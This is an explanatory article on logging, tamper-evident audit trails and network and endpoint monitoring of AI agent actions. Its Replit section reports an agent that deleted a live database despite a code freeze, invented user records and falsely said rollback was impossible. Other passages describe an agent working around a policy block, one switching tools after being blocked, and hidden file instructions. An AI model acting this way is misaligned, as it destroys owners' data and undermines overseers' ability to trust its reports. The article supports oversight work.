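# Application-layer observability and tamper-evident audit trails for AI agent actions

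## What is an agent's audit trail, and who relies on it?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what, when and with what authority, kept for people who were not there. Accountants use one to trace a figure in a ledger back to the transaction behind it, and hospitals use one to see who opened a patient's file. AI agents, programs that act by calling tools under the direction of a language model, create a new need for such records because they can run commands, send email or change a database, often for hours with nobody watching. Afterwards, an agent's owner, a customer or a court may want to know what it did, who allowed it, and whether the record is genuine.

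Most of what we can learn about an agent's run comes from application-layer logging, which records events inside the agent's own software, where prompts, tool names and arguments are readable. Security tools that monitor the network or the machine observe the run from outside that software. A record is tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to it, even if nothing prevents them.

### How an agent acts, and who writes the log

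A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call might name the shell, which runs commands on the computer, and give the command to run. The harness may check the call against its rules or ask a person for approval. It then runs the call and returns the output to the model as new text, and the model either proposes another call or ends the run with an answer. A long task can repeat this loop thousands of times.

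Every call and result passes through the harness, so the harness usually writes the log too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for a tamper-evident recorder, has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic check, the human approval, the command that ran and the effects that followed. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning varies between providers and versions and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

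The model keeps no log of its actions. If a user asks an agent what it did an hour ago, the model generates a new answer from whatever part of the conversation the harness still supplies. Unless the agent uses a tool to read the audit trail, that answer is independent of the trail and can contradict it.

### An invented example: build.py

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a project's code repository. While doing this, the agent runs `python build.py`. The script reads customers.csv, a file of customer records, and uploads it to an outside server.

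The harness records this as one log entry containing the shell tool, the command `python build.py`, the time, any text the script printed, and a code meaning that it finished without error. The entry is accurate, but if the script printed nothing about the file or the server, neither appears in the log, because the harness handed the command to the operating system and the script did the rest.

The same limit applies to real incidents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine, including one in which the agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. A checker could have identified each unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated email tool and the harness had stored the user's consent as structured data. If the agent had used a shell command instead, the checker could have flagged only an unapproved command, not the emails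 the command deleted.

### Debugging logs and audit trails

Engineers were logging agents' runs well before anyone spoke of auditing them. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the common logging tools are designed for a cooperative operator, logs that can change, and a single party that both produces and reads the data. That is reasonable for debugging. A team investigating a slow build, for example, has no motive to falsify the timings and can discard the log after fixing the problem.

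If a customer finds the contents of customers.csv for sale, the company that ran the agent then has an interest in what the log contains. The company also owns the log, so the customer cannot tell whether somebody has edited or removed an entry. An audit trail must be useful to a reader like this customer, who did not see the run and may not trust the people who did.

An audit trail also has to record who authorized what, which debugging rarely needs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical events to decisions such as approvals and waivers. That record covers a model's whole life, from training data to deployment, but the need to record who approved what applies equally to a single agent's run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues,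 2026) reports that existing tools' traces often lack retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, and that only two of the approaches it surveyed protected their records against silent modification.

### Who reads the trail

An engineer needs the exact arguments, outputs and error messages to reproduce a fault. An incident responder, who has to contain the damage, needs to know quickly how far it extends and in what order events happened. In the build.py case, that means the address of the server, the other files the script opened, and whether the upload is still running. The customer needs to know only whether their data was in that file, but must be able to check the answer without taking the supplier's word for it.

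Auditors check whether conduct complied with a rule, but even a long log may not contain the information they need. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, and a person had approved the agent's reworded version. If the log holds only the query and the final email, an auditor cannot distinguish an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around a control. The paper classifies such cases as "undecidable", a third verdict alongside "comply" and "violate". It also proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, adding more of those entries cannot make compliance decidable. For example, if a person must approve every shell command, an auditor cannot check compliance from a log whose format has no field for approvals.

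Regulators want to see that a system operated as intended, and some laws require companies to keep logs for that purpose. Courts have to decide who was responsible, so they need to know whether a record is authentic and who made the decision behind each step. Much of this information comes from outside the run itself. In a hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers have to find out which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies, that information is spread across several tools and email threads.

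Insurers are newer readers of audit trails. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) lists what a claim over an agent's action would require: prompts, execution traces, database operations, the agent's outputs, human approvals and the state of any rollback.

### Hashes and signatures

Making a log tamper-evident relies mainly on two tools from cryptography. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint under a sound hash function. With SHA-256, a widely used function that produces 64 characters, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A customer who records a log file's fingerprint on Monday can recalculate it on Friday, and a mismatch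 means that the file has changed.

Anyone who alters a file can calculate a new fingerprint for it, and the fingerprint does not identify who made the file. A digital signature shows that the file was signed with a particular secret number, called the private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can produce a valid signature. Suppose the harness signs the entry "python build.py, approved by: nobody". If someone later changes "nobody" to "the customer", the old signature no longer matches, and the forger cannot make a valid one without the private key. Anyone who holds the private key can still sign a false entry.

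Nian and colleagues grade how well a log is protected. Their scale starts at no protection, followed by append-only storage, where entries cannot be deleted or reordered. Next are hash-chained logs, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. The highest grade is for signed logs, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

### Integrity, completeness and coverage

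Three properties of a log are easy to confuse. Integrity means that the entries have not changed since they were written. Completeness means that the log has an entry for every action it is supposed to record, such as every tool call. Coverage is the share of the agent's actions that pass through a point where they could be recorded.

A log can have any one of integrity, completeness and coverage without the other two. Suppose the agent in the invented example made ten tool calls, one of them `python build.py`, and the harness crashed and lost three entries. The seven surviving entries may be exactly as written, in which case the log has integrity, but it is incomplete. Its coverage was poor even before the crash, because the script's upload never went through the harness.

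Suppose instead that nothing crashed and all ten calls have entries, but an administrator later changed `python build.py` to `python test.py` in the log. The log is complete for its scope, but it has lost its integrity, and its scope still excludes the upload.

The company could have full coverage and still have a log that is neither complete nor intact. If it runs the agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment through which every file access and network connection must pass, the sandbox could record every action, including the upload. But if the disk was full that afternoon, the log would be missing entries, and if somebody edited the earlier entries by hand, it would no longer be intact.

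Cryptography mainly helps with integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do. An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. They measure this separately, as "record fidelity".

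### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a browser-based programming platform. He had ordered a code freeze, a halt to all changes. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had still deleted the live production database. SaaStr later reported that 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles were lost, and that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

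The earliest account of the deletion came from the agent's chat, and it changed. According to Hackaday (2025), the agent first wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it. It later wrote that it had deleted the data without permission, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) gives the command it named, `npm run db:push`. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "db:push", so even a perfect log entry for it would not show which instructions reached the database. The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible because all versions of the database were gone, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked.

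On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, writing that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and calling this unacceptable. His statement is much better evidence than the agent's confession, because his company ran the platform and had reason to prefer another explanation. On the false claim about the rollback, TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying that the agent lacked "the proper internal docs".

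Responsibility was harder to settle. Development and live data shared a single database, and SaaStr wrote that it had never expected this. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a Replit spokesperson said that developers previously had to configure the separation manually. The Stack was unsympathetic to Lemkin and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent in the chat, it generated the explanation that it had "panicked", but no public record supports this.

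The public had screenshots of the chat, but Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack noted. Replit could learn more from its backups and the checkpoints its platform saved. According to the current version of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, checkpoints capture the code, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reported.

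People without access to those records got basic facts wrong. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss. Ten months later, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) used the incident as a test case and had to rebuild it from public reports, with placeholder timestamps and the model's deliberation marked as opaque. It gives the decisive command as DROP DATABASE, but the agent's chat shows a different command. Only a log of the statements the database received could show what was executed.

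The order of events is also unclear. The agent had invented about 4,000 user records, and *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* treats these as apparently part of the same incident, created by operations that seem to have masked the deletion. But Lemkin was already complaining about fake data on 17 July, the day before he announced the deletion. Timestamped entries for the two operations would settle the order. The paper concludes that any reconstruction has to rest on logs, database state, platform records and backups, not on the agent's narrative. Lemkin came to a similar view, telling Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent, not relied on it, when it told him it had deleted the database.

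## What does logging inside the application record?

Application-layer logging can capture the user's request, a tool's exact arguments and a person's approval, which are hard to reconstruct from outside the software. A log's contents depend on where developers placed the recording code, called instrumentation, and how much content they chose to keep.

### Where developers can place the recording code

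Many developers build agents with a framework, a library such as CrewAI or AutoGen that supplies ready-made parts for the loop of model and tool calls. Frameworks often offer callbacks, functions that run at set moments, such as just before a tool call. Callbacks can read the agent's name, the conversation so far, the proposed call and its result. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* reports that only some frameworks come with instrumentation and the rest rely on outside tools. A November post by OpenTelemetry (2026) lists the steps for adding it to a framework: find suitable extension points, map the framework's operations to standard names, test the result, and maintain the instrumentation as the framework changes.

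A hook in the harness works similarly but runs closer to the agent's action. The harness can give it the result of any automatic check, the approval, and the command as it finally ran, which may differ from the one the model proposed if a rule or a person changed it. In the build.py example, a hook would have the exact command and the script's exit code.

Developers can also wrap a client library, the code through which a program talks to one tool. A wrapper around an email library can record the recipients, the message as sent and the mail server's reply, whichever part of the program sent the message. It can record the user's original request only if other code passes that along. Wrappers inside the harness don't record calls made by build.py, which runs as a separate program with its own libraries.

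A gateway relays calls between the agent and its tools, or between the agent and its model. It can record each request, the credential used and any refusal. LiteLLM makes a gateway for model calls, and its *OpenTelemetry v2* lists the model, provider, token usage and cost among the details recorded. In the build.py example, such a gateway would carry the model's proposal to run the script and, in the next prompt, whatever the script printed. A gateway for remote tools would carry nothing, because the harness runs shell commands on its own machine.

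The server behind a tool can record what the tool did with a request. For example, a database server can log the statements it executed. Public accounts of the Replit deletion lack this evidence. The server can also log which account connected, but if five agents share that account, this log alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The model's provider receives every prompt and returns every tool call, so its records can show what the model proposed. The provider cannot directly see whether the harness carried out the proposal and can only infer this from the output the harness sends back.

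### Traces, spans and identifiers

An investigator who collects records from several of these places needs a way to connect them. Engineers usually do this with traces. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe a trace as the record of an entire run and a span as the record of one operation in it, with attributes that give the details. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the trace, and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Software can use these to rebuild the run as a tree. For the build.py example, with shortened identifiers, the tree might look like this:

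```
trace 7f3a
  invoke_agent coding-agent   span 01  no parent
    chat                      span 02  parent 01  model proposes the command
    execute_tool shell        span 03  parent 01  harness runs build.py
    chat                      span 04  parent 01  model writes its answer
```

The identifiers start in the memory of the program that created them. When the harness calls a tool on another server, it has to send the identifiers of the trace and the current span with the request, usually in an HTTP header called `traceparent`. The server's tracing code reads the header, gives its own spans the same trace identifier, and records the harness's span as their parent. LiteLLM's gateway nests its spans inside the caller's trace this way if the caller sends the header.

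If the harness leaves out the header, the server starts a new trace, and the action is recorded in two unlinked traces. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), which describes a system for linking agents' traces to operating-system records, points to this problem in one product's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. An investigator can try to match the two traces by time, but Wong and Chen consider that unsafe when several operations run at once, because it can blame one agent for another's action.

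The same applies when one agent hands work to another. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool, llmmas-otel, can put the trace context inside the message between two agents and restore it on arrival. In their example, when a Planner agent sends a plan to a Coder agent, the tool records the sender, the recipient, the message's identifier, a short preview and a fingerprint of the text, so a reader can follow the plan from one agent's work into the other's.

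They tested the tool by adding a one-second delay to this kind of handoff and measuring how much longer the whole run took. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition. In the two-agent demonstration, the delay added about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, an existing system in which several agents develop software together, it added an average of 59 seconds but a median of only 6.6. A few very slow runs must account for much of that average, and some of the slowdown may be chance, since the same task can unfold differently each time. The linked spans still let an engineer look for the later steps where the time went.

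A trace identifier is only a label that any program receiving it can attach to other requests, and it doesn't identify who gave permission. The harness could also pass the identifier to build.py, but this would have no effect unless the script had its own tracing code.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open, vendor-neutral standard for producing and collecting traces and similar data. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for attributes, which let one company's software read another's records. The conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository so that the group responsible could work at its own pace (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026), and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that the new repository still gave their status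 as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

The version before the move has separate spans for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines attributes for the tool's name, type and description, the call's identifier and any error. It also defines `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, but both are "Opt-In" and have warnings about sensitive information.

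Prompts and model outputs are also not recorded by default, because they are often large and private. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* confirms that users have to opt in to record the full content of prompts, tool calls and tool results, and LiteLLM has the same default for prompts and responses. With standard instrumentation and default settings, a span would therefore show when the agent used the shell and for how long, but not the command `python build.py`.

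This default is sensible for monitoring speed and cost, but it omits much of what an auditor needs. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The document has only a "TODO" where it should describe a common format for these references, so each company has to devise its own. Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling is harmless when measuring average response times, but it may discard a run that an auditor needs.

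The names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. OpenTelemetry also asks makers of existing instrumentation not to switch to newer names by default, so old and new names can coexist in one company's records. There are also rival conventions. According to the abstract of an October talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026), OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and individual frameworks use incompatible names for the same things.

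In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Datadog engineer Groves (2026) warns that a mismatch may produce no error message and that one layer that does not comply can break the trace of a whole agent run. Someone who searches a year of logs for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss every record that uses the old name, and may conclude that those calls never happened.

TinyFish, an AI company, makes the more basic criticism that the conventions identify the software that ran, which is what a developer wants to know, but not who authorized the agent or under what limits. The tool span, for example, has no attribute for the user, the approver or the policy. Wong and Chen point out that a span can carry almost any extra attribute, so a company could add one called `approved_by`. But without an agreed name and meaning for the attribute, an outside auditor would have to ask the company what it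 contained.

### The build.py call as one record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format intended for auditors from the start. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under the August 2026 version, the harness could record the build.py call as follows (the values are fictitious and the fingerprints incomplete):

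```json
{
  "record_id": "3b9e6c1a-52d7-4f08-9a41-7c0d2e8f5b16",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T15:42:07.318Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:coding-agent.example",
  "agent_version": "4.2.0",
  "session_id": "c81f0a5e-9d34-4b62-8e17-f2a6d90b3c75",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "shell",
    "parameters_hash": "91c4e07b...",
    "authorization_record_id": "e27d5f90-16ab-4c73-b508-4d9e1a7f6c32"
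  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L0",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "e27d5f90-16ab-4c73-b508-4d9e1a7f6c32",
  "prev_hash": "5ad81f3e...",
  "model_id": "example-model-2026-10",
  "output_hash": "d0732b6c...",
  "latency_ms": 2140
}
```

The audit record does not include the command. To protect privacy, the draft bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail and instead requires a fingerprint of the arguments, `parameters_hash`. A company that wants to keep the command itself has to store it in a separate system, linked by `record_id`. Anyone who has both the command and the record can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. If the company has deleted its copy of the command, the record shows only that the agent used the shell, although an investigator who suspects a particular command could calculate its fingerprint and compare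 it with the recorded one.

`parent_record_id` also differs from a span's parent because it identifies the record immediately before this one in the session, whether or not that step led to the call. Here the preceding record happens to be the decision that allowed the command, so `authorization_record_id` has the same value. Trust level L0 means the agent has no cryptographic identity. The record names no separate recording component, so under the draft, readers should assume that the agent's own software wrote it. Sharif regards such a record as weaker evidence than one from an independent component.

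Sharif added the mandatory `record_phase` field in the August version because a log written after an action cannot show that a policy check took place beforehand. The meaning of `outcome` also depends on this field. In a record written before the action, "success" means that the action was allowed to proceed, and in one written afterwards it means that the action finished. A reader who overlooks the phase could mistake a permitted action for a completed one.

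The records take up little space because they contain so little. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes for a year, before compression. The estimate excludes any separate store of prompts and outputs, which could be far larger.

The draft has one author, Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd, and is not a standard. The IETF listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual draft with no intended status as a published IETF document. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 and is marked as work in progress. Its worked example, a £500 payment, needs correction because one record is supposedly written before a sanctions check runs but already gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds.

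### Arguments, policy, approver and result

The fields that matter most in a dispute are the ones that the two formats handle least well.

| | OpenTelemetry tool span | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Full text, off by default | Fingerprint only |
| Result | Full text, off by default | Fingerprint, in a separate response record |
| User who set the task | No field | No field |
| Policy | No field | Optional, in a separate decision record |
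| Approver | No field | Optional, if a person intervened |

An auditor needs the exact arguments of each shell call because the shell tool can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. Even the full command `python build.py` doesn't identify the code that ran, since somebody may have edited the script between runs. The harness could also store a hash of the script, but neither format has a dedicated field for it.

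The policy's version matters because rules change. Suppose the company let its agents run any Python script until Wednesday and has required approval since. An auditor who has only the current policy would wrongly conclude that a script run without approval on Tuesday violated it. In the draft, a decision record can name the policy in its `policy_ref` field. Sharif's example, "payment-policy-v3.2", includes a version number, but the format doesn't require one.

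Recording who approved an action shows whether the agent acted alone or a person accepted the risk. The closest field in the draft is `human_override`, which is for cases where somebody intervened in an action or overrode it. It holds an identifier for that person, preferably a role or pseudonym, so the company also needs a list that links pseudonyms to people. The draft has no separate field for a developer's ordinary "yes". If the agent refers a decision to a person, the escalation record identifies who received the request but has no field for the answer.

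A recorded result of "success" may mean only that a program ended without an error. A program conventionally returns zero in that case, and the harness would translate the zero into "success", which the draft defines as an action that "completed as intended". The harness cannot check what anyone intended. The developer wanted a tidy repository, but the harness would record "success" for the script that uploaded the customers' records, because the script returned zero.

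### Should the log include the model's reasoning?

Many models generate intermediate text, called reasoning, before an answer or a tool call, and it can help explain a choice. Suppose two agents run `python build.py` and leave identical log entries. One ran it to check that the project still worked after the tidying, and the other was following an instruction in a file comment. Reading their reasoning may be the quickest way to tell the cases apart. Seyedghorban and colleagues argue that a bad result can originate much earlier in a run, for example in a missed constraint or a model response that diverted the work unnoticed, and that simple logs are often not enough to find the source. Wong and Chen cite AgentTrace, a system in which AlSayyad and colleagues propose keeping "cognitive" records alongside operational ones.

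The main objection is that the reasoning may not reflect the cause of the action. The model generates both the reasoning and the tool call, and the reasoning can omit the deciding factor. In the second case above, it might mention only testing the build, and nobody could detect the omission from that text alone. Explanations that a model generates afterwards, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked", are even weaker evidence.

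There are also practical objections. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite differences between providers and possible bans on logging. A provider may also withhold the reasoning or return only a summary, so a company that uses models from two providers could have full reasoning for some actions and none for others.

As a compromise, Sharif's draft includes an optional field, `reasoning_hash`, for a fingerprint of the reasoning. This keeps private text out of the audit trail, but the fingerprint can't be used to explain a decision unless someone has kept the text. The draft counts this field as support for explaining decisions, along with a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered, but doesn't specify how to calculate either number. If the model supplies these numbers itself, they are no more reliable than its reasoning.

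The exact input to the model is better evidence than its reasoning. The harness assembles that input, so it can keep a copy even if the provider withholds the reasoning, and the copy would include the comment in the file. An investigator could then remove the comment, resubmit the input many times, and see how often the model still proposes to run the script. This requires access to the same model version, and it yields a probability, not a certain cause. The reasoning is still worth keeping where the provider permits it, because it may help an investigator choose which part of a long input to test.

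### What the log establishes about build.py

With content capture on and extra fields for the user and policy, the harness could record the developer's request to tidy the repository, the exact command, the developer's account and the policy that allowed the command. The request would be particularly useful to the customer whose data leaked, because it would show that the developer had not asked for an upload. That would be hard to learn from network traffic or a list of running programs alone.

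Wong and Chen stress that an agent-level record contains what some integration point reported, and that a shell command in a trace does not prove that the corresponding process ran. OpenTelemetry points out in another November post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. In the build.py example, the harness started the process itself and received its return code, so its log is good evidence that a script ran and returned success. The file access and the upload have no entries because neither passed through instrumented code.

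## What do network inspection and endpoint detection see of the same action?

The harness's log is missing two events, the script's read of customers.csv and the upload. Both went through the operating system, and the upload also crossed the company's network. Many companies already run security tools on both. Network inspection examines an agent's traffic from outside the machine, for example at a firewall. Endpoint detection is security software on the machine that monitors processes, files and connections. Neither relies on the harness, so an investigator can compare their records with the harness's log.

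### The upload in encrypted traffic

The script would almost certainly send the file over TLS, the encryption protocol used for "https" addresses. A network monitor that cannot decrypt the connection can still record the addresses of the developer's machine and the outside server, and the time, size and direction of each packet. The amount of data sent is useful to an incident responder even without the contents. If customers.csv is 40 megabytes and only 20 kilobytes left the machine, the script almost certainly did not send the whole file.

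The monitor can often also record the server's name. A machine usually looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS) before connecting, and TLS normally sends it unencrypted in the opening message. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) calls this name perhaps the most sensitive information TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. The extension it describes, a proposed internet standard since March, lets the client encrypt the name. The monitor may then have only the server's address, which can belong to a content-delivery network that also serves many unrelated sites.

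In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) examine how companies can find agents that employees run without approval. They point out that network traffic shows a connection but not the process that made it. Even if the monitor recorded the server's name, it would not show whether build.py, the harness or an unrelated program on the developer's machine had sent the data.

### What size and timing reveal

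Encrypted traffic still has patterns. An agent sends a prompt, waits, receives a stream of text and may then fetch a web page, and each step produces a different mix of packets. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much an observer can infer from these patterns. They recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs across 20 tasks, hid the addresses, and gave 13 existing traffic-analysis methods only packet headers, sizes, timing and direction.

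All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from benign ones, but a program that labelled every run benign would also have scored 90%, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four detected nearly every run in which an agent attacked a website but none in which it wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Scanning a website produces distinctive traffic, while writing malware looks much like writing any other program.

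The methods did worse on finer distinctions. In 72.7% of runs, the best one identified which of five kinds of work an agent was doing. For individual steps, sorted into 47 groups, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. The methods often confused related steps, such as searching the web and fetching a page. Li and colleagues collected some of the traffic in controlled local environments and warn that timing may differ in real deployments.

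In the build.py case, an analyst using these methods might reasonably suspect that a coding agent had been active shortly before the upload, but could not recover the command or the file name. Canale and Soulis add that traffic analysis requires trained models and a capture point on the network, and that it produces a probability but does not identify a process or a user.

### What a decrypting proxy adds, and where it fails

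A company can read the traffic by routing connections through a decrypting proxy. It first installs its own certificate authority on every machine, so programs trust the certificates the proxy issues. When build.py connects to the outside server, the proxy answers in the server's place, decrypts the request, inspects it, and passes it on over a second encrypted connection.

The proxy could then record the full web address and the contents of customers.csv, which would be very strong evidence of what was sent. Like a model gateway, it could also record the harness's exchanges with the model, including the developer's request.

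Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for a given server, a practice called certificate pinning, so they reject the proxy's certificate and refuse to connect. The company then has to block the program or exempt it from decryption, and the proxy records no more about an exempt connection than any other network monitor would. Decryption can also fail by accident, because some programming libraries come with their own list of trusted authorities and ignore the authority the company installed. If build.py encrypted customers.csv before sending it, the proxy would hold a copy that nobody at the company could read.

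A proxy cannot observe actions that stay on the machine. Reading customers.csv produces no network traffic, and neither would deleting it. Many MCP servers are local programs that exchange messages with the harness through standard input and output. If the model runs on the developer's own computer, its traffic uses a loopback address and never leaves the machine. Canale and Soulis also note that laptops spend much of their time outside the company's network, where only a proxy client installed on the laptop can observe their traffic.

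The proxy also doesn't help much with agents that run on someone else's servers. For example, GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment. If it ran build.py there, the upload would go from that environment to the outside server. The company's network would carry only the developer's instructions and any results sent back.

### The same run on the endpoint

Endpoint software can record which process started which. For a coding agent on the developer's own machine, the relevant part of the record might look like this (the address is fictitious):

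```
coding-agent                      account: dev
  sh -c "python build.py"         account: dev
    python build.py               account: dev
      open     customers.csv      read-only
      connect  203.0.113.25:443
```

This record fills the gap in the harness's log by attributing the file access and the connection to build.py, and by linking build.py to the agent through the process tree, the chain of parent processes. How much of this record a company has depends on the product and its settings. Canale and Soulis describe Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, which records new processes, network connections and, if an administrator enables it, DNS lookups together with the process that made them. Tools often omit routine file reads because there are so many, in which case the customer's file would not appear in the record.

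The record also does not prove that the customers' data was uploaded. Wong and Chen caution that a file access and a network connection by the same process do not prove that data flowed from one to the other. A script can open customers.csv, count its rows and then upload something else. The network monitor helps, since the volume of the upload may match the size of the file, and a decrypting proxy could show whether the upload contained the data.

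The process tree is less informative when the harness acts without starting another program. Many harnesses have built-in tools for editing files or fetching web pages that run inside the harness's own process. The endpoint record would then show that the harness changed a file, but not which tool call changed it.

### Why an agent resembles a person or an intruder

Every process in the example runs under the developer's account. If the developer had typed `python build.py` into a terminal, the record would be nearly identical, except that the shell's parent would be the terminal program. That difference helps identify the agent when it is a recognizable product. It helps less when the agent runs inside a code editor that also starts shells for its human user, or when the agent is home-made and may appear only as `python.exe`.

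Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone, such as talking to a remote service and running commands, is not enough to identify agents. For any agent, they say, one can construct a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to an ordinary service instead of a model. If the two programs behave identically, a detector that considers only behaviour must classify them the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

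They tested the argument on a Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were twins. One rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that held an encrypted connection and had started a shell. A second rule applied the same test to every program. Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. The researchers' own detector also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of five runs. These results somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test. The argument doesn't rule out better behavioural detectors, which might use the characteristic rhythm of a model's streamed output.

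Agents can also look like intruders, because they often use the same techniques. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of the security company's Windows telemetry from June. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of hits, counted by machine, among the rules that blocked activity started by agents. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org with `certutil`, a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked it. After several more attempts, the agent switched to `bitsadmin`, which attackers also favour, and the software blocked that too. The download was legitimate, but human intruders also switch tools after being blocked.

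The Hacker News (2026), reporting on the study, describes narrowing some of the noisier rules according to the agent's parent process, such as `claude.exe`. This would reduce false alarms, but the rules could then miss an attack in which the agent follows instructions hidden in a file, because the resulting commands have the same trusted parent.

### Are endpoint tools blind to agents?

In Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, the security company's chief product officer says of AI agents that "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs" (endpoint detection and response products). Corde gave the interview a week after SentinelOne unveiled a product meant to solve this problem. Corde also correctly criticized network gateways for missing what agents do to the file system. But the claim that Claude on a user's device effectively has the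 model embedded in it is wrong, since Claude's desktop software calls a model on Anthropic's servers.

Sophos's telemetry contradicts the literal claim, because it contains full command lines and process trees that begin with a named agent. Elastic, another security vendor, describes a Claude Code session that opened a tunnel from a developer's Mac to the internet. Elastic's telemetry recorded the steps as ordinary process, file and network events, with a coding agent as the parent process.

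The most widely quoted figures on agents and security alerts come from a third vendor, Intezer. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that about 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. These alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. It classifies 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before agents existed. Another 5.8% were real risks, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off, and 0.02% were attacks.

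Fishbein uses the 685% growth figure inconsistently, applying it to the alerts' share of the total in one passage and to their number in another. The conclusion gives an 18-fold rise in six months, but a 685% increase is slightly less than eightfold. The alert category also covers more than agents' actions. It includes phishing emails that exploit the names of AI companies. The genuine attacks Fishbein found were emails of this kind, and none was carried out by a customer's own agent.

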